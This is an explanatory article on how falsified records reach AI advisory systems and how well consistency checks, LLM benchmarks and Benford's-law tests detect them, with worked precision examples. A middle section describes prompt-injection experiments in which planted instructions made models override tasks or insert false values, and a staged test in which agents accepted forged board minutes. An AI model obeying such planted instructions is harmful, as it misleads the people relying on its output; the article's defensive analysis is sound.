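# Detecting falsified records supplied to AI decision-support systems

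## Falsified records, AI advisers and how detection is measured

Organisations make many decisions based on records that other people supply. A lender reads a company's accounts, a health insurer reads a hospital's claims, and a ministry reads its clinics' monthly returns. Some suppliers falsify their records because money, rank or a job depends on them, and auditors, statisticians and tax inspectors have long had tests for detecting this. AI systems now read the same records. Some recommend decisions and others carry them out, often without anyone looking at the original document. The existing tests therefore have new users, and the same error rates apply.

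An *upstream record* is data that someone outside the AI system created and that the system takes as input, such as an invoice, a ledger, a survey return or a table of official statistics. It is a *falsified record* if someone made or altered it to deceive. A *clean record* is one that nobody has falsified, even if it contains mistakes. A *decision-support system* is software that takes in these records. An advisory system recommends a decision and leaves a person to make it, while an agent also carries the decision out. Many systems of both kinds now run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read records, reason about them and call other software.

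Public health already has AI advisory systems, at least on trial. *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (2025) tested four AI research tools, including ChatGPT 5's Deep Research, on how to divide 1,000 lead-testing kits per city among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, New York and Washington. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a planning method, developed with Ethiopia's health ministry, in which an LLM adjusts a computed plan for upgrading health posts based on experts' verbal advice. An AI agent given the lead-testing task would also order and ship the kits.

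### From a clinic's register to a funding recommendation

A rural clinic might report each month how many births it attended, how many children it vaccinated and how many mothers and newborns died. Staff write each patient into a register, and at the end of the month someone counts the entries and fills in a summary form. In Ethiopia, according to *The false reporter will get a praise* (Estifanos, Gezahegn and colleagues, 2022), a health post sends its summary to a health centre, whose departments each compile their own, and the centre's figures then go to the district, the zone and the region. Along the way the figures enter a national database, which in Ethiopia and many other countries is DHIS2, a web-based system for routine health statistics.

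Software then does most of the processing. Rwanda's Health Intelligence Center, which opened in April 2025, draws on DHIS2, electronic patient files, stock records and civil registration. It puts the data into a common format, validates and aggregates them, and displays the results on dashboards. *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions* (Rwanda Ministry of Health, 2025) quotes the minister as saying that the country uses such data and AI for resource allocation, among other things. An AI adviser at the end of this kind of process receives a table with a row for each clinic and recommends which clinics should get more money.

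People can falsify a figure at every handover before it reaches the software, and they have done so at each one. The first step is the register. In Burkina Faso, where a scheme paid clinics by results, field notes in *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* describe a drug manager filling in the register of sick children at his home, with no patients there, and a birth attendant completing the labour chart for a delivery on a day when she was at a wedding in another city. Falsification also happens at the summary form. An Ethiopian facility manager told Estifanos and colleagues about filling in the form alone, by guesswork, and a health worker described a group of facilities where eleven newborns had died in six months but the report listed only six.

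District offices alter figures too. Meghani, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reasons for and strategic responses to administrative health data misreporting*, interviewed 83 officials in an Indian state that ranked its districts monthly. A district data worker said that before meetings with administrators, chief medical officers would ask for a better figure for payments to community health workers, while the number of births stayed the same. Others described requests to leave weak indicators out of the presentation.

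Each handover also discards evidence. The register has names, dates and handwriting, the summary form has totals, and the adviser gets a single number in a cell. An inspector with the register can check whether the attendant was at work that day, which is impossible from the number alone. *Embedding AI Agents in DHIS2*, by Ejakhegbe, describes a prototype, due for piloting in early 2026, in which AI agents inside DHIS2 help turn paper forms into database entries under human review. Automating the paperwork in this way does not restore the detail that the totals leave out, and accurately copying a false form does not correct it.

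How much harm a false figure does then depends on the rule that turns figures into money. Rwanda's public insurer planned to start paying health centres a fixed sum in advance from November 2025, in place of a fee for each service. Olaniyi, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Approach to Capitation Reform in Rwanda*, give the formula, which comes from an ordinary regression and involves no LLM:

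payment = A × U × M + B × I

M is the number of insured people in the centre's area, and I is the number of past visits from people outside it. A and B are average costs per visit, which the insurer estimates from past claims. U is the yearly number of visits per member. The designers set U to the median for a group of similar centres instead of the centre's own rate, because one centre that inflates its count barely moves a median across a hundred others. Visits from outside the area are the centre's own count, so that part of the payment is only as reliable as the insurer's approval of each visit. One can calculate from the formula how much an inflated count changes the payment, but it is much harder to predict how far one inflated cell will shift the recommendation an LLM writes from the same table.

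### False claims at Kenya's health insurer

Kenya's Social Health Authority, which pays hospitals according to the claims they submit, recently paid some claims based on falsified records. On 8 August 2025, Kenya's Ministry of Health announced the suspension of 40 facilities in *40 Health Facilities Suspended Over Fraudulent Claims to Social Health Authority*, after a month-long audit using the authority's digital system. The ministry alleged that facilities had altered medical records, billed for more expensive procedures than they had performed, recorded outpatient visits as admissions and claimed for ghost patients. It said it would recover funds "already paid out on false claims".

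*SHA Recovers Millions as Health Facilities Admit to Fraudulent Claims* (Kamau, 2026) reports that, a year after those allegations, the authority's chief executive, Mercy Mwangangi, said facilities had voluntarily repaid Sh278 million in fraudulently claimed money. The repayments are better evidence than the allegations because hospitals seldom return money they think they earned, though some may have repaid just to end the matter.

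The amount lost to false claims is disputed. In January 2026, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported a ministry audit that put it at Sh11 billion. A month later the health minister, Aden Duale, told senators that no such loss had occurred. According to Otieno's *Duale* (2026), he said that an AI-driven claims system had by then flagged and rejected claims worth Sh12.7 billion, none of which the authority had paid. He called this "money saved, not lost". His figure is the total value of claims that were flagged, and a *flag* is a test's signal that a record is suspicious, not a finding of fraud. At that point prosecutors had charged 26 people. The total also does not show how many false claims got through.

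### Honest errors, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

Most bad records are probably not falsified. In July 2026 Muchangi (2026), in *SHA rejects one in five claims from hospitals*, reported that the same insurer had rejected, returned or held for missing documents more than Sh8 billion of the Sh40.91 billion in claims from Kenya's county facilities. Forgotten attachments and wrong codes would account for much of that. Falsification differs from error in intent. Meghani and colleagues define data manipulation as fabrication or alteration that serves someone's interests or helps them cope with pressure from above. No test on the numbers measures intent. Some of the inflated indicators in the Indian state counted 45 days of services against a 30-day month, and a clerk who had misread the calendar would have produced the same ratio. When a test finds a discrepancy, a person has to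 find out how it came about.

Falsification also differs from prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that an attacker places in external content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that database records can carry such instructions as easily as web pages can. A clinic that types into a comments field that the software should rank it first has attempted an injection, while a clinic that attended 212 births and reports 412 has falsified a record.

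The usual defences against injection do not protect against falsification. One common defence is a filter that classifies incoming text as ordinary content or attack. A record such as "412 births" contains no instruction and looks the same whether or not it is true, so the filter has no basis for flagging it. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with the more polished injections, which resemble ordinary business email. Catching them becomes as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, "and often without necessary context".

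Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five LLMs draft industrial documents, such as hazard summaries and procurement records, and planted instructions in the source file or at the end of the prompt, in 3,000 trials. Commands to override the task succeeded 48% of the time. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded more often on every task. GPT-4o complied with all of these, and a Claude Sonnet model that never obeyed an override complied with 45%. Watson and colleagues suggest that the models treat a correction as normal work. The false values still arrived as instructions to change something, and no filter was tested, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about records that contain a false number and no instruction. If anything, those should be harder to detect, since the model has no odd request to notice.

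Poisoning of training data happens earlier. Someone plants or alters examples in the data a model learns from, and the model then behaves wrongly even on accurate records. A falsified upstream record doesn't change the model but gives it false information about one clinic. The two can overlap, as Rwanda's insurer is to re-estimate A and B each June from the previous year's claims. An undetected false claim could therefore affect the centre's own payment and then, very slightly, everyone's rates.

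### Three falsifiers

How well a test performs depends on how careful the falsifier is. Some falsifiers invent numbers without considering whether they look plausible. Radio Generation's *Sh11 billion lost to hospital fraud under SHA, reveals CS Duale* (2026) mentions a private hospital in Kenya's Tharaka Nithi county that claimed all 500 of its deliveries as Caesarean sections. The insurer's software rejected the claims automatically. In Kwale county, allAfrica reported, the same software flagged a parent with 381 registered dependants. This could conceivably be a registration error, but a simple rule is enough to catch it either way.

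A *test-aware falsifier* knows which tests will be run and shapes the false record to pass them. The Indian state that Meghani and colleagues studied had automated validation checks, data quality audits and validation committees, and its dashboard scored districts on missing values and outliers. Neither score measures whether a figure is true, since an invented figure can be present and unremarkable. District staff also said that health workers' reports of contraceptive pills given out were calculated from the stock left at the end of the month, not counted as pills were handed over. A check of pills distributed against pills in stock will then always pass, because one number is derived from the other. Staff may have done this to satisfy the check or only to avoid the counting, but in either case the check can't detect a false figure. They also reported inflation of indicators that are hard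 to check against anything else, such as community activities.

The third falsifier controls every record that reaches the system, so comparing those records with one another cannot expose the lie. Some of the Ethiopian midwives worked in a similar situation. One said that managers pushed staff to record 11 deliveries as 21. When such pressure comes from the district office, the register, the form and the district total will all agree.

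In a staged newsroom test in late 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model run a vending machine, with a second agent as its chief executive. No sensors reported what was in the machine, so the agents depended on what people told them. A reporter produced a PDF about the company's legal status and fake minutes of a board meeting that had suspended all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the documents and everything became free, according to an article by the Journal's Joanna Stern, republished by To Vima. The agents had little to weigh against the forgery except their own instructions to make a profit.

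Only an *independent source* helps against this falsifier. An independent source is evidence about the same fact that the person reporting it cannot alter, such as a bank's own confirmation of a balance or a *back-check*, which is a second visit, call or measurement made to verify a report. Some of the Kenyan allegations rest on such evidence, from patients who denied receiving care that hospitals had billed for.

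### What a flag is worth

*Recall* is the share of falsified records that a test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean records that it flags. Someone assessing a flagged record needs the test's *precision*, the share of flagged records that are falsified. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the *base rate*, which is the share of all records that are falsified.

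Suppose that 10 of 200 clinics falsify their reports, a base rate of 5%, and that a test has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics that falsify | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest clinics | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Precision is 8 out of 27, or 30%. A ministry that cut the funding of every flagged clinic would punish 19 honest ones to reach eight others. The test is not worthless, since a flag lifts the probability of falsification from 5% to 30% and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1%. But it is nowhere near what people tend to hear in "80% recall". Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

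precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When falsification is rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate f, because f applies to the large honest majority. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%, whereas halving f would raise it to 46%. Further tests on the 27 flagged clinics can also raise precision, provided the tests fail for different reasons.

The two rates usually move together. Most tests produce a score, and a threshold that misses fewer cases also raises more false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that prompt-injection detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs. One of them, PIGuard, gave its top score to a message confirming a password change. When the threshold was set to hold false alarms at 1%, the detectors missed almost every injected output. On a different benchmark,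 PIGuard caught nearly every injection at the same 1% rate. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the corresponding false positive rate and the set of records used to measure it.

The base rate is even harder to estimate, because falsifiers hide what they do, and Kenya's figures vary widely. Duale told the senators that 248 of the 10,277 facilities connected to the national system were under investigation, or about 2%. By April 2026, according to Kamau, the ministry had closed nearly 1,000 hospitals that it linked to fraud, or about 10% of the same total. Neither share is a true base rate, since investigators can suspect honest facilities and miss fraudulent ones. If they were, the test from the 200-clinic example would have a precision of roughly one in six at 2% and nearly one in two at 10%.

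Measured recall may be unreliable too. Computing it requires records already known to be false, and most of these come from cases that investigators caught or researchers made up for the purpose. Careless falsifiers are easier to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in these records, and the two clinics that the test missed are unlikely to be among the careless ones. If falsifiers learned the test well enough to reduce recall to 20%, with false alarms unchanged, two of 21 flags would be correct. At 10% recall, the test would flag falsifiers and honest clinics at the same rate, so a flagged clinic would be no more likely to be falsifying than one picked at random.

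## Checking that the numbers agree with one another

The simplest test for a falsified record uses only the record itself. Many records contain figures that must agree. For example, the lines of an invoice add up to the amount due, and a clinic's counts of vaccinated boys and girls add up to its count of vaccinated children. Someone who alters only one of these figures creates a contradiction that software can find at once. Company accounts contain many more figures that must agree than most records do, and researchers have recently used them to build several tests of LLMs. Accounts also show why a consistency check misses some falsified records, however well a person or a model applies it.

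### How a company's statements fit together

A company normally publishes three statements for each year. The balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes on the last day of the year. The income statement covers the whole year and subtracts costs from revenue to give net income. The cash flow statement explains why the company has more or less cash than it had a year earlier. In honest accounts without mistakes, the following relations hold:

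- Assets equal liabilities plus equity. Assets are what the company owns, including money that customers owe it. Liabilities are what it owes to others, and equity is the remainder, which belongs to the owners.
- Net income is the same on the income statement and at the top of the cash flow statement.
- Closing cash on the cash flow statement equals cash on the balance sheet.
- Each opening balance equals last year's closing balance, unless the company has announced a correction.
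- Retained earnings, the profits that the company has kept since it began, rise by net income minus whatever it paid out to shareholders.

For example, a small wholesaler had revenue of 300 and costs of 280 this year, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Its net income was therefore 20, and it paid its owners a dividend of 5. The first two columns of figures are its true balance sheets.

| | Last year | This year | This year, with a fictitious sale of 20 |
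|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Receivables (money customers owe) | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Stock | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Land | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total assets** | **200** | **215** | **235** |
| Liabilities | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Share capital | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Retained earnings | 70 | 85 | 105 |
| **Liabilities plus equity** | **200** | **215** | **235** |

The cash flow statement starts from the net income of 20 and subtracts the 10 rise in receivables, which is income that has not yet arrived as cash. The business therefore brought in 10 in cash. After the dividend of 5, cash rose by 5, from 40 to 45, as the balance sheet shows. Retained earnings rose by 20 − 5 = 15, from 70 to 85.

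Suppose someone changes only this year's receivables, from 40 to 60, to impress a lender. The four assets now add up to 235, but the total is still 215. Raising the total to 235 would make it disagree with liabilities plus equity, which still come to 215. The cash flow statement also shows receivables rising by 10, while the balance sheets show a rise of 30.

### Why a fictitious sale passes

The last column of the table shows what happens if the wholesaler records a sale of 20 to a customer who does not exist. Double-entry bookkeeping enters every transaction in two places, so the sale adds 20 to revenue and 20 to receivables. Net income becomes 40, retained earnings become 105 and both sides of the balance sheet come to 235. The cash flow statement starts from 40 and subtracts the 30 rise in receivables, which leaves 10 of cash from the business, as before. Cash is still 45, and every relation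 in the list still holds.

The check fails because all three statements come from one ledger. If the company compiles them correctly, they will agree whether or not the entries in the ledger describe real events. The pill counts in the Indian state passed their check for much the same reason, since staff calculated one figure from the other. The false sale distorts some ratios that fraud scores rely on, but the accounts still add up. To find out that the sale never happened, someone has to contact the supposed customer or notice that the money never arrives.

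In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built test cases from enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies. They point out that the figures in fraudulent accounts may agree with one another while the managers' explanation of them is false. For instance, managers might credit growing demand for a profit that came from booking revenue too early.

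Consistency checks catch honest mistakes as well as falsified figures. They should work better against people who alter the finished document than against people who alter the ledger behind it. A borrower who edits one figure in a PDF before sending it to a bank leaves that figure inconsistent with every total and statement that depends on it.

### Fixed rules on the accounts of 43 companies

The most detailed measurements come from *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), a benchmark (a set of test cases with known answers). Panda built it from annual reports that 43 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, filed with the SEC. The data came in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable label to each figure, and had an average of 37 current-year figures per company. A program made altered copies by changing one figure at a time, usually by 0.5% to 20%, up or down at random. The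 full set has 43 clean cases and 1,942 altered ones.

Panda first ran a program, with no LLM, that checks 15 relations. It caught 52.8% of the altered cases and flagged none of the clean ones. It caught every alteration that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of those that broke a sum within a statement and 14% of those that broke a link between years. The size of the alteration hardly mattered. The program caught a change of half a percent in any figure its rules covered, but missed a change of 20% in other figures.

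Once the rules allow a tolerance, the size of an alteration matters, because one smaller than the tolerance passes. A tolerance is useful because companies report in whole thousands or millions, so sums can be slightly off in honest accounts. When Panda let the two sides of a relation differ by up to 1%, recall fell to 38.6%, and at 5% it fell to 21.5%.

The 15 rules produced no false positives because they could not fail on a clean case. Panda dropped companies whose filings did not reconcile, calculated some missing totals from the accounting relations, and used only rules that hold exactly in the resulting data. Real filings often fail such rules. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,545 error messages that an industry committee's automatic rules had produced for the filings of 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. At least 830 of the messages came from rules about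 calculations and signs. Most of these were presumably mistakes in preparing the XBRL file, so they would be false positives in a search for falsification.

Panda then increased the number of rules from 15 to 30. The program flagged every company, so recall and the false positive rate both rose to 100% and a flag gave no information. Some of the new rules hold only when the data list every item. One set capital expenditure, which is spending on things like buildings and equipment, equal to all the cash that the company used for investing. Companies also buy other companies and sell investments, and the extracted data left those items out, so the two sides could differ by more than 1,000% in honest accounts.

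### Fourteen runs with language models

An LLM that knows some accounting might do better than either set of rules, because it could recognise which relations apply to the figures it is given. Panda tested this on a smaller sample of 43 clean cases and 62 altered ones in which the model could see the altered figure. Fourteen models completed the test, each judging every case once. The prompt gave them a checklist of relations to work through step by step, and told them to flag only genuine errors and ignore small rounding differences.

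The last column below applies the formula for precision to a base rate of 5%, as in the example of the 200 clinics.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 6% |
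| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, MiniMax M2.5 (identical results) | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven of those nine flagged every statement. Ranking the models by recall alone would put these seven at the top, but their accuracy was 59%, the share of altered cases in the sample.

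Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had correctly calculated a discrepancy that had an innocent explanation. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the accounts because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement did not list, such as prepaid expenses. For Amazon, it subtracted tax from pre-tax income to get $60.9 billion, but reported net income was $77.7 billion. The difference came from Amazon's share of the profits of companies it partly owns, among other items.

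GPT-4.1 passed only two clean companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, and their visible items happened to roughly add up. It called Berkshire Hathaway's accounts "internally consistent within the level of detail given". None of its 41 false alarms included a qualification like that.

These models made the same mistake as the program with 30 rules. The prompt encouraged it with a checklist item on whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, which they don't at most large companies. Panda concludes that a calculator would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed that the visible items fall short. A model has to recognise that a partial list need not add up to the total. Panda also wrote a version of the prompt that warns about omitted items but did not run it across the models, so it is unknown how much a warning would reduce the false alarms. The checklist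 is probably not the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement when given a general instruction without a checklist.

### How good was Claude Sonnet 4?

Claude Sonnet 4 sorted all 105 cases correctly, but part of that score came from a flaw in the test. The program that altered the figures did not round the results, so a figure of $532 million, raised by 0.5%, became $534.66 million in a statement where every other number was in whole millions. Some of the model's explanations cited the odd decimals instead of a relation that failed. When Panda rounded the altered figures and ran the model again, its recall fell from 100% to 79%, and it still flagged none of the clean statements. In the same comparison, Qwen 3 235B fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66.1%. Panda did not repeat the test for the other models, so their recall in the table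 may be too high.

The model caught 79% of altered accounts and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, but 43 is too few to establish that it never raises them. Panda calculates that the true false positive rate could be as high as 8.2%. If 5% of accounts are altered, precision could be from 34% to 100%. At 34%, a lender who acted on every flag would wrong about two honest companies for each falsifier it caught.

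The result also did not carry over to later versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, newer models from the same company, both flagged every clean statement. Panda ran them through a command-line tool with its default settings, which may account for part of the difference. Anyone who relies on a model for this kind of check would have to test it again on clean records after every update or change of settings.

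All of these companies are famous, and their filings are probably in the models' training data. A model might therefore detect an altered figure for Cisco because it was trained on the true one. It could not do that for a small supplier or a rural health centre, so it might detect a smaller share of the altered figures in their records.

The larger limitation is that each alteration is one random change to one figure, which resembles a typing error much more than a fraud. Panda acknowledges that real falsifiers usually adjust several statements together so that they still appear consistent. The 15 rules would miss the wholesaler's fictitious sale. An LLM might still notice something odd about the sale, but not by checking sums. None of the fourteen results therefore measures how well a model detects deliberate falsification by someone who keeps the books.

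### Newer models on complete documents

GPT-5.5, one of the models that flagged everything in Panda's test, did much better on a different one. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 test documents, mostly financial and economic reports. The inconsistencies included wrong sums, wrong cross-references and statements that contradicted an accounting rule. Each model listed every inconsistency it could find in a document, along with the conflicting passages, and succeeded if the list included the inserted one.

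GPT-5, the best model in the original test, found 64% of the inconsistencies. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), by the same team at Kensho, S&P Global's AI company, reports that GPT-5.5 found 76%. GPT-5.5 found 84% in quarterly company reports, up from 73% for GPT-5, but only 60% in the much longer municipal bond disclosures, up from 43%. Recall is rising with each generation, and all of these models have since been superseded.

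The test has no clean documents, so it gives no false positive rate to compare with Panda's, but it does give some idea of precision. Experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's suggestions that did not match the errors they had inserted, and judged more than half to be real inconsistencies that the original writers had missed. In 50 research papers, 136 of 196 suggestions were real. In financial documents, GPT-5 found about one such mistake per document.

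A list of conflicting passages is useful for detecting falsification even when part of it is wrong, because a reviewer can check each pair in minutes. Checking the tables in an annual report takes about four hours, according to experts whom Lovering and colleagues interviewed. But honest people leave about one inconsistency in each document, so even a perfectly accurate checker would flag a large share of documents that nobody had falsified. A lender that automatically refused a loan whenever a model found a contradiction would mostly be rejecting applicants for poor proofreading.

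### Human reviewers and real filing errors

People are not very good at this either. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models and human reviewers on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses, with 4,123 inserted errors. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the models, which combines precision and recall, at 48%. The human reviewers scored 64%.

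GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that require reasoning across a document, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table, while the human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were right, compared with 85% of the reviewers' flags. In one case, GPT-4o flagged the year 2025 as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's latest quarterly report. Its precision was low partly because a flag counted as right only if the model also named the correct type of error.

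Two other results from FinED-Bench suggest that models could score much higher than this. Letting the small model Qwen3-8B reason before it answered raised its F1 from 17% to 40%. Training a larger version, Qwen3-14B, on similar examples raised its F1 from 43% to 54%. However, He and colleagues left out balance sheets and income statements because, they argued, errors there often come from the underlying data and checking them takes extensive historical records. Their scores therefore show how well models check the prose and tables around the accounts, but not the accounts themselves.

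Unlike the tests with inserted errors, FinAuditing uses errors that companies really made. Wang and colleagues built 1,102 cases from the automatic error messages and gave them to 13 LLMs. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when given two items from a filing and asked which of three kinds of structural error connected them. The best model was right 14% of the time when it had to find a reported value and calculate what it should have been. The models could write only 512 tokens per answer, roughly 400 words, which left little room to work through a calculation. Most of the best model's failures were answers in the wrong format, so the 14% probably understates what models can do.

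Even so, fixed rules had already found all of these errors, using the file in each XBRL filing that lists which items add up to which total. That file removes much of the guesswork that the models failed at in Panda's test, where the statements were missing many items. Where a full XBRL filing exists, it makes sense to check the sums with ordinary software and to use an LLM, if at all, to look into the discrepancies that remain. A scanned balance sheet from a small supplier has no such file, so a model or a person has to judge which items are missing.

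### Checking accounts against the transactions behind them

Auditors normally look beyond the published statements. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can compare statements with the transactions behind them, using a benchmark also known as AuditBench. They collected 371 statements of S&P 500 companies. Because real transaction records are confidential, they had GPT-4 invent transactions that add up to each line. GPT-4 then inserted errors into copies of the statements by deleting or adding a row, changing a number or moving an item to the wrong category.

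Both models in the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, correctly judged every statement in the samples. They did much better than most newer models did in Panda's test, probably because every line now had a complete explanation, so the models did not have to guess what was missing. The invented data also made the task easier than real auditing, where a company may have millions of transactions, too many to fit into a prompt.

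The two models did far worse at the rest of the audit. On statements with a single error, GPT-4 named the type of error 90% of the time and the right row 74% of the time, but its first choice of accounting standard was correct only 26% of the time. It completed the whole process, including a corrected table, 4% of the time, and 3% when there were several errors. The criteria were strict, as the corrected table had to match the original almost word for word. Still, a clerk who gets a correct warning that points to the wrong row may well question an honest entry.

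With a list of transactions, the system can also check reported totals against individual entries, but the list is still the company's own record. If the wholesaler's books contain a sale to a customer who does not exist, that sale will appear in both the list and the revenue line, so comparing the two will reveal no error.

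## Testing digits against Benford's law

A person who makes up amounts for hundreds of fictitious sales tends to choose amounts that differ from those in real trade. One common test checks the first digits for this difference. It needs only a long list of amounts, with no second record for comparison.

### How often each digit comes first

In many collections of real figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb found this in 1881 after he noticed that the early pages of logarithm tables were the most worn, according to Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*. Frank Benford, a physicist at General Electric, rediscovered the pattern in 1938. Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d:

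P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

A number begins with 1 if it lies between 1 and 2, between 10 and 20, between 100 and 200, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase has the same length, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 9 to 10 takes up 4.6%. If the values in a list spread smoothly over several powers of ten, the share that begin with each digit will be close to that digit's share of the scale.

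Steady growth has the same effect (Harford, 2011, *Look out for No. 1*). An economy growing by 5% a year takes 14 years to get from 1 billion to 2 billion, but only about two to get from 9 billion to 10 billion, so its size begins with a 1 for much longer than with a 9. Converting the figures into another currency makes no difference, because it moves every number the same distance along the scale. The law also tends to hold for lists that mix many kinds of transactions, even if no single kind follows it.

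According to Linville, in *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis*, the numbers must measure the sizes of similar things, have no built-in minimum or maximum other than zero, and not be labels, such as invoice or bank account numbers. Many lists do not meet these conditions. A shop that prices most goods at 9.99 will have too many 9s, and an insurer that pays a fixed tariff for a delivery will see the same first digit on every such claim. Limits also distort the digits. Harford points out that if staff need receipts only for expenses over £20, they may file many claims for £18 and £19, which adds 1s to the list. Auditors have more direct ways to find entries kept just under an approval limit.

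A clinic that attends 40 to 90 births a month will never report a monthly total that begins with 1. An AI adviser that tested the clinic's monthly returns against Benford's law would flag them even if they were honest. The test suits long lists of payments, invoices or customs values much better.

### Chi-square and the mean absolute deviation

The economist Hal Varian suggested in 1972 that the law could expose made-up figures, on the assumption that people who invent numbers spread the first digits fairly evenly. Survey organisations now use the law as one of many checks for invented interviews. Linville tested the assumption on 101 graduate accounting students, who saw 20 sample invoice amounts and then together invented 2,525 more. None claimed to know about Benford's law.

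| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under the law | 760 | 445 | 315 | 245 | 200 | 169 | 146 | 129 | 116 |
| Students' amounts | 668 | 381 | 256 | 244 | 235 | 212 | 208 | 179 | 142 |

The students used too few low digits and too many high ones, but the distribution was still far from even. They probably picked up part of the pattern from the samples or from everyday experience with prices.

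The chi-square test turns the nine differences into one number. With p(d) for the share of amounts that begin with d and N for the length of the list, the formula is

χ² = N × Σ (p(d) − P(d))² / P(d)

In a long list that follows the law except for random variation, χ² averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. The students' amounts have a χ² of about 100, so the test flags them easily.

For a given departure from Benford's law, χ² grows with the number of values, so the test flags even trivial departures in a very long list. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated that in a list of a million numbers, evenly spread first digits in fewer than 0.5% of them are enough to push the average χ² past the 5% significance threshold when the rest follow the law.

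Mark Nigrini, an accounting scholar who did much to bring the law into auditing, therefore recommended the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is the average difference between the observed and expected shares:

MAD = (1/9) × Σ |p(d) − P(d)|

He wanted "a test that ignores the number of records" and set fixed thresholds based on his experience with many data sets. A MAD below 0.006 means close conformity, 0.006 to 0.012 acceptable conformity, 0.012 to 0.015 marginally acceptable conformity, and anything above 0.015 nonconformity. The students' amounts have a MAD of 0.019, so they count as nonconforming.

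### Why the thresholds flag short honest lists

The MAD does depend on the number of records. Even when a list follows the law, chance moves each share a little away from its expected value, and it moves the shares further in a short list. The share of amounts that begin with d has a standard deviation of √(P(d)(1 − P(d))/N). For the digit 1 in a list of 100 amounts, that is 4.6 percentage points. The average distance from the expected share is about 0.798 times the standard deviation, since √(2/π) = 0.798 for a normal distribution. Averaged over the nine digits, √(P(d)(1 − P(d))) is 0.294. This gives

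expected MAD = 0.798 × 0.294 / √N ≈ 0.235 / √N

Cerqueti and Lupi (2022) derived the general form of this result in *Severe Testing of Benford's Law*. Cano-Rodríguez confirmed the number by simulation, generating 100,000 lists of 100 numbers, almost all of which followed the law. The lists' average MAD was 0.0235.

An honest list of 100 amounts has an expected MAD well above the 0.015 threshold. Cerqueti and Lupi's results imply that the MAD of honest lists has a standard deviation of about 0.066/√N, so about nine in ten honest lists of 100 amounts exceed the threshold. If 5% of suppliers falsify their lists of this length, and the test catches all of them, about one flag in 18 will be correct. The expected MAD of an honest list falls below the threshold only when the list has more than about 245 amounts.

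The table shows how the test changes with the length of the list. The last column is Cano-Rodríguez's calculation of the share of amounts that must have evenly spread first digits before the average χ² reaches the 5% significance threshold.

| Amounts in the list | Expected MAD if honest | Honest lists above 0.015 | Invented share needed for a χ² flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0235 | about 90% | 39% |
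| 500 | 0.0105 | about 6% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | under 0.1% | 13% |
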